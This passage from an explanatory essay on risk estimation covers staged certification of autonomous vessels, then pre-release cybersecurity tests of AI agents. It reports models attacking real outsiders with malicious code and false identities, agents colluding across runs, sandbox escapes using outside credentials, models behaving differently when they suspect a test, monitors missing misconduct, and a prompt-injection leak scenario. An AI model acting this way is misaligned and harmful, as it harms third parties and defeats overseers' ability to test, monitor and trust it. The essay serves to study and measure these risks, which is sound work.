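Although twenty interviews can reveal a gap in responsibility, they can't show that the new judgement would fill it. *Safe to operate itself safely*, Cranfield University's page for Spayne's doctoral project, says the framework is still being tested in workshops. Full accreditation also depends on a long record of safe operation, so it would face the same problem as test drives of self-driving cars.

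### Staged certification

The Naval Authority, which certifies the Ministry's vessels, already works in stages. Bain, its deputy head, reports that it has certified more than 50 boats that have nobody aboard and are under remote control. The International Maritime Organization calls this degree 3 autonomy. At degree 4, the vessel makes its own decisions. Bain describes three routes to certification at that level:

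- **A cleared range:** the vessel may operate by itself if nobody else is within 3 nautical miles, or if it has proved that it can predict how close other traffic will come. Otherwise, an operator must be able to take control.
- **Proven performance:** the vessel may operate among other traffic if it can detect uncharted objects far enough away or work out how close they will pass. It should detect them at least as far away as a person at the helm would.
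- **Simulation:** an independent body tests whether the vessel follows the international collision rules in a simulator. This route allows the most freedom, though the certificate may restrict the places or situations in which the vessel can operate.

The second route has an advantage in open waters, because a vessel can detect a drifting container without knowing what it is. The third depends on what the simulator includes. Bain doesn't give a maximum collision rate for any of them.

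To illustrate the effect of a cleared range, suppose a boat spends 100 hours on trial. In coastal waters, it would have to avoid one vessel an hour, and its chance of hitting each one could be from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. On the range, other vessels would stray too close twice during the trial, and the operator would fail to take over in time once in 1,000 attempts.

- Coastal waters, no operator: 100 × 0.000001 to 0.01 = 0.0001 to 1 collision
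- Cleared range: 2 × 0.001 = at most 0.002 collisions

The second figure assumes that the boat hits every vessel unless the operator intervenes, so it doesn't depend on the software. The restriction therefore limits the harm and gives the duty holder a defensible upper estimate for the trial. The estimate still depends on the operator and the radio link. At a closing speed of 30 knots, the operator has six minutes to act when a vessel is 3 nautical miles away. That is ample time, but the estimate would be wrong if the fault that sent the boat off course also cut the link.

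The trial included only two encounters with other vessels, so it provides almost no evidence about the risk in coastal waters. Engineers learn less about how the boat behaves around other vessels when the range keeps those vessels away, but they can stage encounters with unoccupied target boats. After 300 staged encounters without a collision, the rule of 3/n gives an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the probability of a collision in an encounter of that kind.

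That could be enough for a supervised stage. If the operator's failures are independent of the software's, 100 hours in coastal waters would lead to at most 100 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.001 collisions. Barker and colleagues recommend this gradual approach, which they call "crawl, walk, run". But removing the operator raises the upper bound a thousandfold, to one collision in 100 hours. Months of safe supervised operation would justify that last step only if there were records of what the software would have done each time the operator took over.

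## AI agents on computer networks: estimates from tests before release

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, writing code, visiting websites and sending messages. The Naval Authority can keep other traffic three nautical miles from a boat on trial, but no such distance protects people from an agent with an internet connection. Its user may ask it to book a train, repair a database or look for security flaws, so its developer can't define an operational domain as narrow as dry roads in daylight. Nobody can list all the situations it will meet, for the same reasons as with the truck. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests before release, in which they give the agent selected tasks and count how often it does something dangerous.

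### Why severity has no physical limit

An AI agent on a network acts by sending data to other computers, so the harm it can do depends on what those computers store or control. A command that deletes a hospital's records may be no longer than one that deletes a spare photograph. Distance doesn't reduce the harm, whereas a vehicle can hurt only the people it reaches, and its weight and speed limit the damage. Thousands of copies of the same model may also be running at once, all with the same weaknesses.

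An agent's access usually limits the harm it can do. An agent that can only edit files on an isolated computer can ruin those files, and one with a £50 spending cap can waste £50. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) describe the harm from advanced AI in general as potentially unbounded, unlike the harm from a rocket, which may fail catastrophically but only within limits that engineers understand well.

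Restricting internet access during a test limits harm only while the restriction works. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported four incidents during cybersecurity tests in which the model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

Without a limit on severity, even the average is hard to estimate. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 unauthorised actions cost £100 to put right, and the other one costs £100 million. The average is about £100,000. A test that records 100 such actions has a 90% chance of including only the £100 ones, in which case its average would be too low by a factor of 1,000. Missing the worst case matters far less for the truck, whose worst accident might kill several people, compared with one in a typical fatal accident.

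### From a hazard list to a risk level

Nuclear and space engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an accident sequence, much as in the truck's brake example. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted this method for AI in a spreadsheet workbook. Assessors work through four groups of items: the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (whatever lets it act, such as internet access) and the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item in turn at its highest plausible level, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible.

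The assessors look for hazards from incompetence, such as an agent deleting the wrong database, and from competence, such as an agent achieving something that nobody wanted. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, and consider those harms harder to predict because nothing has failed in the usual sense.

Next, the assessors write each hazard as a chain of events. In one example, a company's agent reads documents from outside the company, and an attacker plants one that contains hidden instructions. The agent later retrieves the document and sends confidential data to the attacker. With invented probabilities for one company over one year, the chain looks like this:

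- an attacker plants a document: 0.2
- the agent retrieves it: 0.5
- the agent follows the instructions: 0.1
- no other safeguard stops the message: 0.3
- 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or a 3 in 1,000 chance of a leak

The assessors place this result in a likelihood band. They also choose one of six severity levels, which run from marginal to globally catastrophic and have reference points for deaths, economic loss and environmental damage. The workbook counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, then combines the estimates into a report card with a risk level for each category of harm.

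The answer depends heavily on the unit being assessed, as Geary warned in 1991. If 10,000 companies use the same agent, the expected number of leaks is 30 a year, so a leak somewhere is almost certain. An assessor who rates the scenario for one company could put it in a very different cell of the matrix from an assessor who rates it for the whole market.

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer coarse bands to exact probabilities because there is little history to draw on. When members of a team disagree, they compare their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against complacency, but it tends to make the estimates too high for the hazards on the report card. The overall estimate can still be too low because assessors may miss specific hazards within the broad categories, as with the Bristol guidewords. The workbook's most detailed level contains only examples, which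 assessors have to supplement.

### What a test before release can reveal

Tests can expose some of those missing hazards. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data, on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking.

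AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused the code, and investigators found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs, but each had only about nine runs. A model that took such actions in a quarter of runs would still have about an 8% chance of taking none in nine.

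The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so one run could make misconduct in another more likely. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35% if the runs had been independent. AISI had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity, and an estimate based on agents working separately would have left out the collaboration.

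Testers can also replay an incident and change one thing at a time, which is impossible with a fatal road accident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the most serious run just before the attack, with simulated replies in place of the real internet. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model receives during long tasks, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, but when asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

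The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. The model still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 31%). Such an instruction is therefore worth having, but a supplier couldn't rely on it to prevent attacks. Users would normally put it in the task itself, where it might work better.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted the runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

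| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Every model faced the same challenges, so easier tasks don't explain these differences. A company choosing between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 for security work has good reason to prefer Mythos 5.1, even though it doesn't know how often either would misbehave on its own network.

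The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. When Opus 5.5 stopped short of an attack, the reason given in its written reasoning was usually that the attack was harmful or outside the task. For GPT-5.5, the reason was usually a practical obstacle, so its attack rate might rise where attacks are easier.

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, left its test environment less often than Mythos 5 in controlled tests. For these tests, Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agent. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's November 2026 report on the release.

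### Why a test rate is not a likelihood

Mythos 5 now has three published rates of unsafe conduct.

| Test | Conduct counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's July exercise | Unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 21% |
| AISI's 100 simulated challenges | Attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Use of credentials or files from outside the sandbox | 39% |

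All three can be correct, because they are averages over different scenarios and count different things. Test designers choose scenarios that are likely to provoke bad conduct, since routine tasks such as booking trains would reveal little. In the 100 simulated challenges, for instance, each run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond its intended scope.

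To estimate how likely an attack is in actual use, an analyst must also know how often users put an agent in a comparable situation. If users give the agent 10 million tasks a day, and it attempts an attack in 60% of those that resemble the simulated challenges, the number of these attempts depends on how many tasks resemble the challenges.

- One task in a million is similar: 10 × 0.6 = 6 attempts a day, or about 2,200 a year
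- One task in a billion is similar: 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 attempts a day, or about two a year

The test result is the same in both cases. Analysts could settle the matter by weighting each scenario by how often it really occurs, as engineers do when they simulate a child running into the road, but nobody knows those frequencies. A developer could estimate them from records of what users ask for, although they would keep changing as new uses appeared. The analyst would also have to account for the filters, which AISI switched off but which are active for ordinary users.

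Not every attempt causes harm, either. The maintainer in the July incident refused the code, and AISI judges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. An analyst therefore also needs to estimate the probability that an attempt succeeds, which could rise as models become more capable.

### When a model suspects a test

A language model's behavior can depend on whether the task looks like a test. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, so researchers can count how often that reasoning mentions the possibility of being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended.

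The measured rate of unsafe conduct is a mixture:

**measured rate = share of runs with suspicion × rate with suspicion + share without × rate without**

Suppose the model had also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox runs, where the measured rate of unsafe runs was 3.1%. If suspicion makes no difference to its behavior, the rate without suspicion is also 3.1%. If the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, all the unsafe runs came from the other 4%, and the rate among those runs is 0.031 ÷ 0.04, or about 78%. There is no evidence for this extreme case, but the measured rate alone can't rule it out.

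Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs in the simulated challenges. Later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1%.

A model can also look worse than it is if its reasoning treats the people it deals with as fictional, because it may then do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in a real exercise.

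That is only a partial excuse, because during the July exercise Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as simulated for reasons that the researchers judged invalid. For example, the model often inferred that the software project's maintainer was a machine because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, which many human programmers use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model describes the setting as simulated in its reasoning.

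Researchers can reduce the problem by making simulations more realistic, or by comparing runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test. The comparison is imperfect because the less convincing scenarios may differ in other ways, and a model's written reasoning may not show everything that affects its behavior.

### How a developer reaches a rating

Developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as a major cyberattack. Developers may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and may use words instead of numbers. This makes the code at least as flexible as clause 9.8.2 of the British defence standard.

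Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives its estimates in words. Its section on misalignment, meaning behavior the developer did not intend, resembles a safety case with eight main claims. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that its safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment has gone unnoticed. It then assesses specific pathways to harm, lists the argument's limitations and gives an overall rating.

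The hardest claim to support is that Anthropic is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that is present across most situations. The company bases this on four arguments, drawn from its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could make a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness.

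Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of such misalignment is 10% before any checks, and that each of two checks would miss it one time in five. If the checks are independent, passing both lowers the chance to about 0.4%. If anything that escapes the first check also escapes the second, the chance is about 2.2%, roughly five times as high. A model that recognises tests could pass several of them for the same reason. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

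Another of the eight claims is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. This is the part of the argument that hazards nobody listed would affect. No test can prove the claim, although an incident can disprove it.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because disclosures about its models' conduct in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It also rated Mythos 5.2 "low", according to Help Net Security, although that model's rate in the sandbox test was about a thirteenth of Mythos 5's. The rating is therefore a judgement based on all the evidence and isn't determined by any single test. Anthropic also gives no frequency for the rating that could be compared with a limit on tolerable risk.

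The claim that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe depends partly on monitoring software that reviews records of what the agents did. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of events can repeat the agent's mistakes, just as a risk calculation that relies on the truck's own cameras can repeat the cameras' errors. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning would have made the actions look acceptable.

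Searching old records is still one of the few ways to find out how often such conduct occurs outside planned experiments. After its four incidents, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This makes many hidden cases less likely, but four known incidents provide only a small test of the search's reliability. A method that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.
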